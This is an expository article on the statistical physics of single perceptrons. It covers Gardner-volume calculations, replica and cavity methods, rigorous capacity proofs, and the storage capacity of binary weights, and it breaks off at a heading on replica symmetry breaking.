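# The Gardner volume and the binary perceptron: storage capacity and typical-case generalisation of threshold units

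## What does it mean for a threshold unit to store patterns or to learn a rule?

A perceptron is a unit that multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. It is among the simplest models of a neuron. Since the late 1980s physicists have studied it with methods they developed for disordered magnets. They take a random training set and ask how many of the possible weight vectors classify all of it correctly. The size of that collection of weight vectors is called the Gardner volume, after the physicist Elizabeth Gardner. It shrinks as the training set grows, so physicists ask how large the training set can get before no weight vectors remain, and how well a unit from the remaining collection labels new inputs. The answers depend heavily on which values the weights may take. With real-valued weights a perceptron can store about 2 random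 patterns per weight, compared with about 0.833 when each weight must be +1 or −1.

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, used the name "perceptron" for a hypothetical nervous system of many units, each of which fired when its excitatory and inhibitory inputs added up to at least a threshold. The system retained information in the connections between units, not as a stored copy of the stimulus. Later writers used the word for a single unit. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways one unit can divide a set of points in two and derived from that count a capacity of two random patterns per weight. Cover's better-known journal paper followed in 1965.

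Gardner (1987) calculated an upper limit on storage for a neural network, and two further papers in 1988, one of them with Bernard Derrida, extended the method. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, a tribute to Gardner, explained that the method was new because it measured the volume of all the weights that store a given set of patterns, rather than the number of patterns that a particular learning procedure can store. This gives the capacity of the best possible network without specifying a learning procedure. The network was an associative memory, in which N units feed one another and each stored pattern has to be a state that the network does not leave. If the connections need not be symmetric, this requirement splits into N separate ones, one for each unit and its incoming weights, so the problem reduces to one about a single perceptron.

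### The unit and its training set

A perceptron with weights w receives an input ξ and outputs the sign of w·ξ, the sum of the products of their entries. The threshold is fixed at zero, which Horner and Kühn (1996), in their review *Neural Networks*, note is the right choice when positive and negative values are equally likely. Doubling every weight changes no output, so only the direction of w matters and we can fix its length.

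The weight vector of a continuous perceptron, often called a spherical perceptron, can be any point on the sphere of radius √N. In a binary perceptron, or Ising perceptron, each of the N weights is +1 or −1, so the possible weight vectors are the 2^N corners of a cube. These corners all lie on the same sphere, because each is at distance √N from the centre. Every binary perceptron is therefore also a continuous one, and restricting the weights to ±1 cannot increase the number of patterns the unit can store.

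A pattern is an input together with the label it should get, y = +1 or −1. In the standard set-up, the N components of each input are independent random numbers, either Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, or +1 and −1 with equal probability. The choice between them makes little difference for large N. With P patterns and N weights, the load is α = P/N, the number of conditions per weight. Some papers call it the constraint density.

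How comfortably a unit classifies a pattern is a matter of the pattern's stability,

Δ = y (w·ξ)/√N.

The stability Δ is positive when the unit gives the right label and negative when it gives the wrong one. A sum of N random terms is typically of size √N, so dividing by √N keeps Δ of order one however large the unit is. One can require every pattern to have Δ ≥ κ, where κ is the margin, rather than only Δ ≥ 0. Mézard points out that larger stabilities widen the basin of attraction in an associative memory, so the network recovers a stored pattern from a more damaged version of it. Roughly the same holds for a single unit. If weights and inputs are all ±1, reversing one input changes Δ by 2/√N, so a margin of κ guarantees the right answer after any set of fewer than κ√N/2 reversals.

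### Random labels and a teacher's labels

The labels can come from two places, and the choice makes two different problems.

In the storage problem, a coin toss sets each label independently of the input, so there is no rule to learn. The question is whether any weights reproduce all the labels. The storage capacity is the load above which, with probability tending to one, no weights can do this for a random training set.

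In the teacher-student problem, a second perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights and generates all the labels. The student receives the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights. A solution always exists, because the teacher's own weights reproduce every label. The quantity of interest is the generalisation error ε, the probability that the student mislabels a new random input. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat storage as the extreme case of learning from a noisy teacher, where the noise is so strong that the labels carry no information. On this view, any student in the storage problem has an error of exactly 1/2 on new inputs, however well it has memorised the old ones.

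Cover had already studied how random labels affect the classification of new inputs, in a slightly different way. He called a new point ambiguous if, among the planes that correctly separate the training set, some put the point on the positive side and others put it on the negative side. He showed that, for random labels, a new point is ambiguous with high probability until the number of patterns is large compared with the number of weights.

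### Each pattern removes half of the weight space

A solution is a weight vector that classifies every training pattern correctly or, if a margin is required, satisfies Δ ≥ κ for every pattern. For a fixed pattern ξ, the condition y(w·ξ) ≥ 0 puts w on one side of the plane in weight space that passes through the origin perpendicular to ξ. This reverses the usual picture, in which the weights define a plane in input space. Each pattern confines the weight vector to a half-space, and the solutions are the admissible weight vectors that lie in all P half-spaces. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, describe the whole subject as the intersection of a fixed set with random half-spaces. A positive margin shifts each plane about κ away from the origin, so each pattern allows less than half of the sphere.

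Three binary weights are enough to watch this happen. There are eight weight vectors to begin with.

| Input | Label | Weight vectors that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | all corners of the cube | 8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | + | (+,+,+), (+,+,−), (+,−,+), (−,+,+) | 4 |
| (1, 1, −1) | + | (+,+,+), (+,+,−) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1) | + | (+,+,+) | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | − | none | 0 |

The first input gives the sum of the three weights, so a weight vector remains if at least two of its entries are positive. The second input removes (+,−,+) and (−,+,+), for which the sum is −1, and the third removes (+,+,−) in the same way. The one remaining vector, (+,+,+), gives +1 on the fourth input. If that input was randomly labelled −, no binary perceptron stores all four patterns, and the capacity of this sequence is three. If the labels come from the teacher (+,+,+), the fourth label is +, and the student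 has already identified the teacher after three patterns. More generally, a pattern labelled by a teacher removes solutions only if the remaining solutions give it different labels. Cover called such a pattern ambiguous.

The Gardner volume is the size of the set of weight vectors that remain consistent with the data. For binary weights it is a number of corners, here 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0. For continuous weights it is an area on the sphere, usually given as a fraction of the whole. Lucibello and Malatesta also explain its Bayesian meaning. If the student starts with every weight vector equally likely and rules out those that contradict the data, the remaining vectors are still equally likely. The fraction that remains is the probability that a perceptron picked at random at the start would have produced exactly the observed labels.

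### Why binary weights are harder

A continuous perceptron still has solutions after the fourth pattern is added. The weight vector (√3, 0, 0) has the right length and classifies all four patterns correctly, each with a stability of exactly 1. It gives zero weight to the second and third inputs, which a binary perceptron cannot do.

A second difference is the shape of the solution set. If w and w′ are two solutions for the continuous perceptron, any mixture of them in positive proportions also classifies every pattern correctly, because its output on each pattern is the sign of a sum of two terms that both have the correct sign. Rescaling the mixture to length √N changes no sign, so every point on the shorter arc between two solutions is also a solution. The solution set is therefore convex on the sphere, which makes it a single region with no holes. The argument still works for a positive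 margin, because a weighted average of two vectors on the sphere is never longer than √N, so rescaling it can only raise the stabilities. It fails for a negative margin. Convexity also makes the continuous problem comparatively easy to solve. Rosenblatt's learning rule, which corrects the weights whenever the unit misclassifies a pattern, always reaches a solution after finitely many corrections if one exists, as Horner and Kühn recall.

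With binary weights, the half-spaces cut out the same convex region, but only the corners of the cube inside it count as solutions. For example, the first and last rows of the table are (1, 1, 1) with label + and (−1, 1, 1) with label −. Two corners satisfy both, (+,+,−) and (+,−,+). They differ in two weights, and changing only one of these gives (+,+,+) or (+,−,−), each of which misclassifies one pattern. The arc between the two solutions through (√3, 0, 0) lies entirely inside the region but passes through no other corner. A search that flips one weight at a time and never accepts an error therefore gets stuck at the first solution it finds. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, there may be exponentially many solutions that are still scattered like this.

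### From the angle between two units to an error rate

In the teacher-student problem, an exact formula gives the student's error rate in terms of the angle θ between its weight vector and the teacher's. The labels that the student and teacher assign to a new input depend only on the input's projection onto the plane containing these two vectors. For Gaussian inputs, this projection is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane.

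The teacher's label changes sign along the line perpendicular to its weight vector, and the student's along the line perpendicular to its own. These two lines cross at the angle θ as well. They divide the plane into four wedges, and the two units disagree in two opposite wedges of angle θ each. Together those take up 2θ out of the full 2π, so ε = θ/π. Since both vectors have length √N, the cosine of θ is their normalised inner product R = (student·teacher)/N, the overlap. Hence

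ε = arccos(R)/π.

An overlap of 0 gives an error of 1/2, the same as guessing, and an overlap of 1 gives an error of 0. A binary student that differs from its teacher in only 5% of the weights has R = 0.9 and still mislabels about 14% of new inputs. Close to R = 1, the error is approximately √(2(1−R))/π, so halving the number of wrong weights reduces the error only by a factor of about 1.4.

For Gaussian inputs the formula is exact at every N. For ±1 inputs it becomes accurate only as N grows, because the sums then approach Gaussians by the central limit theorem. The three-weight example is too small for the formula to be accurate. After two patterns, the only weight vectors that fit both are the teacher (+,+,+) and the student (+,+,−). Their overlap is 1/3, for which the formula gives an error of 0.39. The true error is 1/2, since the two disagree on four of the eight possible ±1 inputs.

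### Large units, typical cases and worst cases

With three weights, nearly everything depends on which patterns are drawn. The theory removes this dependence by letting N and P go to infinity together while the load α = P/N stays fixed. This scaling is natural because a binary perceptron starts with 2^N weight vectors, and a pattern with a random label removes half of the remaining ones on average, so it takes a number of patterns proportional to N to change the exponent substantially.

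Cover's analysis of real-valued weights shows that chance has less effect on capacity as the number of weights, N, grows. If random patterns are added one at a time until the unit can no longer store them all, the largest number it stores has the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get N heads, which has mean 2N and standard deviation √(2N). For three weights that is 6 patterns, give or take 2.4. For a million weights it is two million, give or take about 1,400, so the load at which storage fails is practically fixed. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) defines capacity for binary weights in the same way, as the largest number of patterns for which a solution exists, divided by N. This ratio is random, so its convergence to a constant has to be proved.

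A typical-case statement holds with probability tending to one over random training sets in this limit, so it can fail for rare training sets. It assumes a particular distribution of inputs and source of labels. A statement about generalisation must also specify how the student picks among the solutions, since different solutions have different errors. The choice of teacher does not affect the result. Rotating the sphere turns any continuous teacher into any other without changing the distribution of Gaussian inputs, and reversing the signs of some input components does the same for binary teachers, so we can take the teacher to be all ones. The typical volume can differ from the mean volume because the volume varies so widely between training sets that a few exceptional sets can dominate the mean.

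Worst-case bounds come from statistical learning theory and assume much less. The classical bound, in the form given by Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019) in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, limits the gap between a unit's error on the training set and its error on new inputs. It is called worst-case because it holds for every weight vector at once, and for any data distribution and any teacher. The training examples are still drawn at random, so the bound can fail on an unlucky sample, with a small probability chosen in advance.

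Three weights are enough to show the difference between averaging over students and bounding the error of all of them. After two patterns, two solutions remain. On ±1 inputs, one has error 0 and the other has error 1/2. A student chosen at random from the two has an expected error of 1/4, but a bound that holds for both cannot be lower than 1/2.

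## How is the typical volume of solutions calculated?

The mean Gardner volume is easy to calculate. In the storage problem with continuous weights and no margin, the planes perpendicular to the P inputs cut the weight sphere into regions. All weight vectors in a region give the inputs the same labels, so each region is the solution set for one of the 2^P possible labellings. If no perceptron can produce a labelling, its solution set has zero volume. The solution sets together fill the sphere, and coin tosses set the labels, so all 2^P labellings are equally likely. The mean volume is therefore exactly 2^(−P) of the sphere. For binary weights, the planes divide the 2^N possible weight vectors among the labellings in the same way, so the mean number of solutions is 2^(N−P).

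Both results hold at every load, which suggests that the mean is the wrong quantity. With five patterns per weight, a large continuous perceptron almost never has a solution, yet the mean volume is still 2^(−5N). The mean follows the same formula below and above the capacity.

### Why the mean misleads

Suppose that each new pattern's plane has 90% of the remaining solutions on one side and 10% on the other. A fair coin toss decides which part survives, so each pattern multiplies the volume by 0.9 or 0.1. The mean factor is 0.5, as it would be for any other split. After 20 such patterns, the mean volume is 0.5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^(−7), of the starting volume.

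The most likely outcome, however, is ten factors of each kind, which leaves a volume of about 3.5 × 10^(−11), roughly 27,000 times smaller than the mean. The mean is so much larger because the 0.6% of training sets in which the larger part survives at least 16 times out of 20 contribute 96% of it.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of independent terms. As the number of patterns grows, the logarithm per pattern converges to its average of −1.20 for nearly every training set, although the volume itself does not concentrate around its mean. An average logarithm of −1.20 corresponds to a factor of 0.3, so the typical volume is 0.3^20, or 3.5 × 10^(−11).

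Patterns for a real perceptron do not all split the solutions 90 to 10, and the splits are not independent. But Lucibello and Malatesta give essentially this reason for averaging the logarithm. The volume is a product of many random contributions, so its distribution is roughly log-normal, and the most probable value of such a variable is far from its mean. The quantity to calculate is then

φ = lim (1/N) ⟨ln Z⟩ as N → ∞,

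where Z is the Gardner volume and the angle brackets stand for an average over training sets. This φ is the entropy of solutions, and the typical volume is roughly e^(Nφ). Physicists call an average of the logarithm quenched. An annealed calculation averages Z first and takes the logarithm afterwards.

Jensen's inequality relates the two. The logarithm is a concave function, so its average can never exceed the logarithm of the average:

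φ ≤ φ_ann = lim (1/N) ln⟨Z⟩.

In the example, the two sides are −1.20 and −0.69 per pattern. They would be equal only if every pattern split the solutions evenly. For the perceptron without a margin, the annealed entropy is −α ln 2 with continuous weights and (1−α) ln 2 with binary weights. The annealed value is always an upper bound on the typical value, but it does not determine how far below it the typical value lies.

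### From powers to a logarithm

The average of ln Z is hard to calculate directly, whereas averages of Z², Z³ and so on are manageable. The replica method uses these powers to reach the logarithm. Gardner took it over from the theory of disordered magnets, or spin glasses. It rests on the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (1/n) ln⟨Z^n⟩ as n → 0,

which follows from the fact that Z^n is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is small.

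For the random factor of 0.9 or 0.1, the right-hand side before the limit is −0.446 at n = 2, −0.693 (the annealed value) at n = 1, −1.144 at n = 0.1 and −1.198 at n = 0.01, approaching the correct value of −1.204. In this example we can compute the average for any real n. For the perceptron, the average is tractable only when n is a whole number, because Z^n then measures the ways of choosing n weight vectors, called replicas, that all solve the same training set. The method finds a formula for whole n and then treats n in that formula as a real number that can go to zero.

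The first step is the average over patterns. Fix n weight vectors and draw one random pattern, which gives each of them a stability. For Gaussian inputs, the n stabilities are normal variables with mean zero and variance one, and the correlation between numbers a and b is the overlap of the two weight vectors,

q_ab = (w_a · w_b)/N.

The probability p that all n stabilities reach the margin κ therefore depends only on the overlaps. Since the patterns are independent, the n weight vectors satisfy all P of them with probability p^P. Inputs of ±1 give the same result for large N, because only the mean and variance of the inputs matter in that limit.

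For a given training set, the copies are independent, but each pattern couples all N weights. Averaging over training sets makes the weights at different positions independent and couples the copies through their overlaps.

The next step is to group the sets of n weight vectors by their overlaps. The volume of sets with given overlaps grows or shrinks exponentially with N, say as e^(Ns), where s depends on the overlaps. With P = αN,

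⟨Z^n⟩ ≈ ∫ exp{N [s + α ln p]} dq,

where the integral runs over all the overlaps. When N is large, the overlaps with the largest exponent dominate the integral, and one can replace it by its largest term. This is the saddle-point method. It reduces a sum over exponentially many weight vectors to a maximisation over n(n−1)/2 numbers.

It is not obvious how to let n go to zero when each pair of copies has its own overlap. Replica symmetry is the assumption that every pair has the same overlap, q, which removes this difficulty. It is a natural first guess because the copies are introduced only for the calculation and nothing distinguishes one from another.

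Equal correlations make the stabilities easy to represent. Each one is √q x + √(1−q) v, where all the copies share the random number x and each copy has its own v. Both are standard normal variables. For a given x the copies are independent, and each reaches the margin with the same probability. Let Dx = e^(−x²/2) dx/√(2π) be the Gaussian measure, and let H(u) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. Then

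p = ∫ Dx [H((κ + √q x)/√(1−q))]^n,

where the sign in front of x makes no difference, because x is as likely to be positive as negative. For small n the logarithm of this expression is n times ∫ Dx ln H, with the same argument inside H. The factor n cancels the 1/n in the identity, and the limit is finite.

### The entropy formulas

What remains is s, the only part that depends on the kind of weights. For continuous weights it is half the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of overlaps. With every overlap equal to q, the determinant is (1−q)^(n−1) (1−q+nq). Dividing by n and letting n go to zero gives

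φ = min over q of { ½ ln(1−q) + ½ q/(1−q) + α ∫ Dx ln H((κ + √q x)/√(1−q)) }.

Here the maximum over overlaps becomes a minimum over q because the exponent contains one overlap for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of copies, and this number is negative when n is between 0 and 1.

For binary weights, counting sets of copies with a given overlap requires a second variable, q̂. It acts like the strength of a magnetic coupling between copies, which one adjusts until the overlap comes out at q. The result is

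φ = extremum over q and q̂ of { ∫ Dx ln[2 cosh(√q̂ x)] − ½ q̂(1−q) + α ∫ Dx ln H((κ + √q x)/√(1−q)) }.

The terms without α form the entropic part, which measures how much of the weight space is available at a given overlap. With no patterns, both q and q̂ are zero. The binary entropy is then ln 2, since all 2^N corners are solutions, and the continuous entropy is zero, since every point on the sphere is a solution.

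The α term is the energetic part, and it is the same for both kinds of weights. Because φ is stationary in q, the integral ∫ Dx ln H equals the rate at which φ changes with the load. This rate is the average logarithm of the fraction of solutions that remain solutions when one more pattern is added. Each value of x describes a particular new pattern, and H is the fraction that remains for that pattern, like the 0.9 or 0.1 in the earlier example.

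Lucibello and Malatesta show that q also has a direct geometrical meaning. If one draws two solutions at random for the same training set, their overlap is almost always close to q. Binary solutions therefore differ in a fraction (1−q)/2 of their weights. The same number measures how strongly the training set determines individual weights. For binary weights the equation for q is

q = ∫ Dx tanh²(√q̂ x),

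where tanh(√q̂ x) is the mean value of one weight over all solutions. A weight that is +1 in half of the solutions contributes nothing to q, and a weight with the same sign in every solution contributes 1.

Solving the continuous formula numerically at zero margin gives these values:

| Load α | Overlap q | Annealed entropy | Entropy φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.35 | −0.38 |
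| 1 | 0.59 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | −1.04 | −1.59 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.39 | −∞ |

At q = 0, the expression in braces equals the annealed entropy. The typical entropy is the minimum over q, so it cannot be higher, as Jensen's inequality requires. When q is small, a new plane passes near the middle of the solution set and splits it almost evenly, so the annealed value is nearly right. Later splits are more uneven. At a load of 1, half of all new patterns split the solutions more unevenly than 79 to 21, and at a load of 1.5, more unevenly than 93 to 7. N multiplies the gap between the two entropies in the exponent, so even with 100 weights and 100 patterns, the mean volume is about ten million times the typical one.

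### Where the continuous volume vanishes

As the load rises, q approaches 1 and the solutions crowd together. To find the load at which this happens, take q close to 1 in the formula for continuous weights. The argument of H is then very large, positive or negative. For large positive u, ln H(u) is close to −u²/2, and for large negative u it is close to zero. Only patterns with x > −κ contribute, and the expression in braces becomes approximately

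[1 − α f(κ)] / [2(1−q)] + ½ ln(1−q), with f(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t+κ)².

If α f(κ) is less than 1, the first term rises to infinity as q approaches 1, so the minimum lies at some smaller q and the volume is positive. If α f(κ) is greater than 1, the expression falls without limit as q approaches 1, and the entropy is −∞. The storage capacity is therefore

α_c(κ) = 1/f(κ) = 1 / ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t+κ)².

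If a weight vector is chosen without looking at the training set, its stabilities are standard normal variables. The function f(κ) is the mean squared amount by which they fall short of κ, counting patterns that reach κ as zero. A continuous perceptron reaches its capacity when the squared shortfalls of such an untrained unit, summed over all P patterns, equal the number of weights.

At zero margin half of the patterns fall short, and f(0) is half the variance of a standard normal variable, or 1/2. The capacity is then 2 patterns per weight. For other margins the integral has the closed form

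f(κ) = (1+κ²) Φ(κ) + κ e^(−κ²/2)/√(2π),

where Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. A margin of 1 gives f(1) = 2 × 0.8413 + 0.2420 = 1.925 and a capacity of 0.52. Demanding that every pattern clear the threshold by one standard deviation thus costs about three quarters of the capacity. In the other direction, the formula gives the largest margin that any continuous perceptron can achieve at a given load. At 0.52 patterns per weight that margin is 1.

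With continuous weights, the volume of solutions can shrink towards zero without limit, so an entropy of −∞ can mark capacity. This criterion fails for binary weights because the solutions are individual corners of a hypercube, and their number cannot fall below one without reaching zero. Applying it anyway gives an impossible capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27.

### An exact count of labellings

Cover's count of the labellings that a continuous perceptron can produce confirms the value of 2 at zero margin without using replicas. Each such labelling corresponds to one region on the weight sphere, so the labellings can be counted by counting regions.

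Let C(P, N) be the number of regions into which P planes cut the sphere of weight vectors with N components. Adding another plane increases this number by one for every region that the new plane passes through. To count those, look only at the new plane. The old planes cut it into pieces, one for each region it passes through, and since the plane has one dimension less than the whole space, there are C(P, N−1) pieces. Hence

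C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

A single plane always makes two regions. Applying the rule repeatedly from there gives

C(P, N) = 2 [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ].

The count is the same for any inputs in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. Gaussian inputs are in general position with probability one. The count goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

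With three weights, the numbers of regions for one to six patterns are 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 and 32. All labellings are possible for up to three patterns, but only 14 of the 16 are possible for four patterns and 32 of the 64 for six. Exactly half of the labellings are possible whenever P = 2N, as in the six-pattern case. The bracket then contains the first half of the binomial coefficients in row 2N−1 of Pascal's triangle, and the second half has the same values in reverse order, so C(2N, N) is half of 2^(2N).

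For random labels, C(P, N)/2^P is the probability that a solution exists. It equals 1/2 at a load of 2, whatever the size of the unit. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives a Gaussian approximation for this probability. The counting formula and its approximation give these probabilities:

| Weights N | Load 1.8 | Load 2 | Load 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
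| 100 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

Cover's count and the replica calculation give the same capacity, which is good evidence for the replica calculation because the two arguments have nothing in common. But this agreement tests only the capacity at zero margin, since Cover's count doesn't apply to other margins and gives the number of regions without their sizes.

Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, found the mean size of a non-empty solution set. C(P, N) regions fill the sphere, so the mean is 1/C(P, N) of the sphere. With four patterns and three weights, a solution exists with probability 14/16, and the solution set then covers 1/14 of the sphere on average. The product is 1/16, the annealed mean for four patterns.

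Their result also shows that, at a load of 1, the gap between the mean and typical volumes comes entirely from the unequal sizes of the regions. The planes make exactly 2^N regions at that load, one for each labelling, so no solution set is empty. Most regions are far smaller than average, and comparatively few large ones occupy most of the sphere. Labels chosen by coin toss are equally likely to pick any region, but a randomly placed teacher is more likely to fall in a large one, so the teacher-student problem needs a separate calculation.

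### What the replica method takes for granted

Several steps in the derivation lack a mathematical justification. The saddle-point method gives the leading behaviour of ⟨Z^n⟩ as N goes to infinity at a fixed whole number n. The identity for the logarithm instead requires n to go to zero at fixed N before N goes to infinity. The derivation does not prove that the two orders give the same result, or that the formula for whole n still holds between 0 and 1.

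Taking the logarithm also causes a problem, because even far below capacity a finite training set has some chance of being unsolvable, for instance if two identical inputs have opposite labels. Then Z = 0 and ln Z is −∞, which makes the average −∞ too, however improbable such cases are. A careful statement therefore has to cut the logarithm off at some very negative value.

Replica symmetry is an assumption about the solutions themselves. Its meaning is hard to see in the replica calculation, which takes the number of copies to zero. Mézard made it clearer by rederiving Gardner's results with the cavity method, which uses no replicas. This method adds one element to a large system and requires the enlarged system to have the same statistical properties as the original.

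The first element to add is a pattern. Its stability is a sum of N small terms, one for each weight, and varies from one solution to another. If the weights are only weakly correlated across the solution set, this sum is Gaussian, with variance 1−q and a mean equal to the pattern's stability for the average of all solutions. The mean differs for each new pattern and is itself Gaussian, with variance q. The fraction of solutions that remain valid is therefore the same H as in the replica formula, and x can now be read as the position of the new pattern relative to the centre of the solution set.

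Adding a weight gives an equation for q. The new weight changes every stability by order 1/√N, which matters only for patterns whose stability was already within about that distance of κ. The first part of the argument gives the number of these patterns, from which the distribution of the new weight follows. The new weight must be statistically like the old ones, and this condition fixes q. The resulting equations are the same as those of the replica method.

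Mézard assumes that the weights are weakly correlated across the solution set, and that the stabilities of different patterns are too. Together, these assumptions amount to replica symmetry. Both fail if the solutions form several widely separated groups, because knowing some of a solution's weights then reveals which group it belongs to, and hence many of its other weights.

### How convexity gives a proof

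For continuous weights and a non-negative margin, the solution set is convex, so it cannot break up into separate groups. Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2003) used this convexity in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* to prove that Gardner's entropy formula holds at every load up to capacity and that the entropy diverges to −∞ beyond it.

They start from the Brunn–Minkowski theorem. If parallel planes cut a convex body into slices of dimension d, the d-th root of a slice's volume is a concave function of its position. The logarithm of the volume is then concave too, and in a space of many dimensions this usually makes the volume fall off very steeply on both sides of the largest slice. To apply the theorem, they let the length of the weight vector vary and add a quadratic penalty for length, which keeps the problem convex. They can then show that solutions vary along any fixed direction by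 an amount of order one, although the weight vectors have length √N. It follows that the mean squared correlation between two weights is at most of order 1/N, which is the weak correlation that Mézard had to assume.

With that established, Shcherbina and Tirozzi could make the cavity argument rigorous. The argument works most easily when the constraints are smooth, so they replaced the sharp requirement Δ ≥ κ with a function that falls gradually from one to zero, then made the function sharp again at the end. They expected this last step to be routine, but it was technically the hardest part. Proving that the formula gives an upper bound on the volume was fairly simple, but proving the lower bound took much more work.

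Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, found a much shorter proof for the capacity alone. It starts by giving every weight vector a penalty, which is the length of the vector of its P shortfalls. A solution exists if some weight vector has no shortfall, so the question is whether the smallest penalty is positive. This depends on all PN random inputs at once. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes replaces them by just P + N random numbers and gives a lower bound on the penalty of about

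√N [ √(α f(κ)) − 1 ].

The first term is the total shortfall of an untrained unit, and the second is the largest reduction that adjusting its N weights can achieve. If α f(κ) is greater than 1, the bound is positive, so there is almost certainly no solution.

The other half of the argument shows that solutions exist below this load, and it relies on convexity. For a non-negative margin, one can allow weight vectors shorter than the standard length without changing the answer, because stretching a short solution to full length cannot lower its stabilities. The permitted weight vectors then fill a solid ball, which is convex, so by optimisation duality one can swap the minimum over weights with the maximum in the definition of the penalty. The comparison theorem then also works in the other direction, showing that a solution almost certainly exists when α f(κ) is less than 1. The upper and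 lower bounds on the capacity therefore agree at Gardner's value.

The stretching step fails when the margin is negative, and so does the second half of the proof, but the first half does not depend on the sign of κ. For negative margins, Stojnic therefore showed only that 1/f(κ) is an upper bound on the capacity, as the mathematician Michel Talagrand had conjectured. If the unit may misclassify a fixed fraction of the patterns, choosing which ones is a combinatorial problem, and Stojnic's *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors* (2013) shows that the replica predictions are again upper bounds. Binary weights lie at the corners of a cube, which do not form a convex set. Stojnic's *Discrete perceptrons* (2013) proves that the replica-symmetric value for ±1 weights, the impossible 4/π at zero margin, is also an upper bound.

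## How many random patterns can binary weights store?

Counting alone limits a binary perceptron to one random pattern per weight. At zero margin, the mean number of solutions for N weights and P patterns is 2^(N−P). Since the number of solutions is a whole number, the probability that at least one exists cannot exceed this mean. With 100 weights and 110 patterns, the mean is 2^(−10), so at most one in 1,024 random training sets has a solution. At any load P/N above 1, this probability goes to zero as N grows.

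The same bound can be understood in terms of information. N binary weights have 2^N settings, so for given inputs they can produce at most 2^N of the 2^P possible labellings. As Lucibello and Malatesta put it, a capacity above 1 would mean storing more than N bits in N bits. But the bound does not show that a load of 1 is achievable, which would require the weight vectors to be spread evenly enough over the labellings that few labellings have none.

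### A volume that shrinks too late

In 1988 Gardner and Derrida applied the replica-symmetric calculation to binary weights and looked for the load at which the overlap q between two solutions reaches 1, as it does at capacity for continuous weights. The entropy formula for binary weights has two conditions. The first is q = ∫ Dx tanh²(√q̂ x), and the second is

q̂ = α/(1−q) ∫ Dx [g(u)/H(u)]², with u = (κ + √q x)/√(1−q),

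where g is the standard normal density. Close to q = 1, the first condition becomes √q̂ ≈ √(2/π)/(1−q) and the second becomes q̂ ≈ α f(κ)/(1−q)², with the same f(κ) as in Gardner's capacity formula. The two agree only if

α = (2/π)/f(κ),

which is 2/π times the capacity of a continuous perceptron. At zero margin this gives 4/π, or about 1.27.

At a capacity of 4/π labels per weight, a hundred binary weights would store 127 random labels, which is more than the counting bound allows. Gardner and Derrida themselves showed that replica symmetry had to be broken. Stojnic proved that 4/π is an upper bound on the capacity, but could lower it only to the counting bound.

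### Where the entropy reaches zero

The replica-symmetric formula goes wrong well before 4/π. Solving the two conditions numerically at zero margin gives these values:

| Load α | Overlap q | Weights that differ between two solutions | Annealed entropy | Entropy φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 44% | 0.555 | 0.550 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 37% | 0.416 | 0.396 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 30% | 0.277 | 0.228 |
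| 0.8 | 0.54 | 23% | 0.139 | 0.035 |
| 0.833 | 0.56 | 22% | 0.116 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 15% | 0 | −0.20 |

The last row is impossible because, for 1,000 weights, an entropy of −0.20 means about 10^(−87) solutions, and the number of solutions must be either zero or at least one. The formula applies only up to the load at which the entropy reaches zero, about 0.833. Krauth and Mézard (1989) concluded in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* that this load is the capacity.

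Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, turned this recipe into a precise definition. They proved that, for loads in an interval around 0.833, the two conditions have exactly one solution with q in a specified range, and that the entropy of this solution falls as the load increases and crosses zero once. The load at which it crosses zero is therefore well defined, but this does not prove that it is the true capacity.

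The table also shows that the mean number of solutions is misleading near capacity. With 1,000 weights and 800 patterns, the mean is 2^200, or about 10^60, whereas the typical number is about 10^15. At a load of 0.9, the mean is 2^(0.1N) weight vectors per labelling, but nearly all labellings have none.

Most of this unevenness arises because the planes of random inputs cut the sphere into unequal regions, and most labellings get a small region that contains no corner of the cube. If the inputs are orthogonal, the planes meet at right angles and all 2^P regions have the same size and shape. *Perceptron capacity revisited* (2007) predicts a capacity of 0.940 for random orthogonal inputs and reports 0.938 from exhaustive searches of small units. Making the regions equal therefore raises the capacity by well over half of the gap between 0.833 and 1.

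Some larger networks close the gap. A parity machine is a two-layer network that outputs the product of the signs of its hidden units. According to *Information theory of a multilayer neural network with discrete weights*, parity machines store one bit for each bit of weight if each weight has few enough possible values for the number of hidden units. The average overlap between their solutions stays at zero up to that capacity, so their annealed and typical entropies agree, as the perceptron's would if its overlap q stayed at zero.

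### What one step of replica symmetry breaking adds

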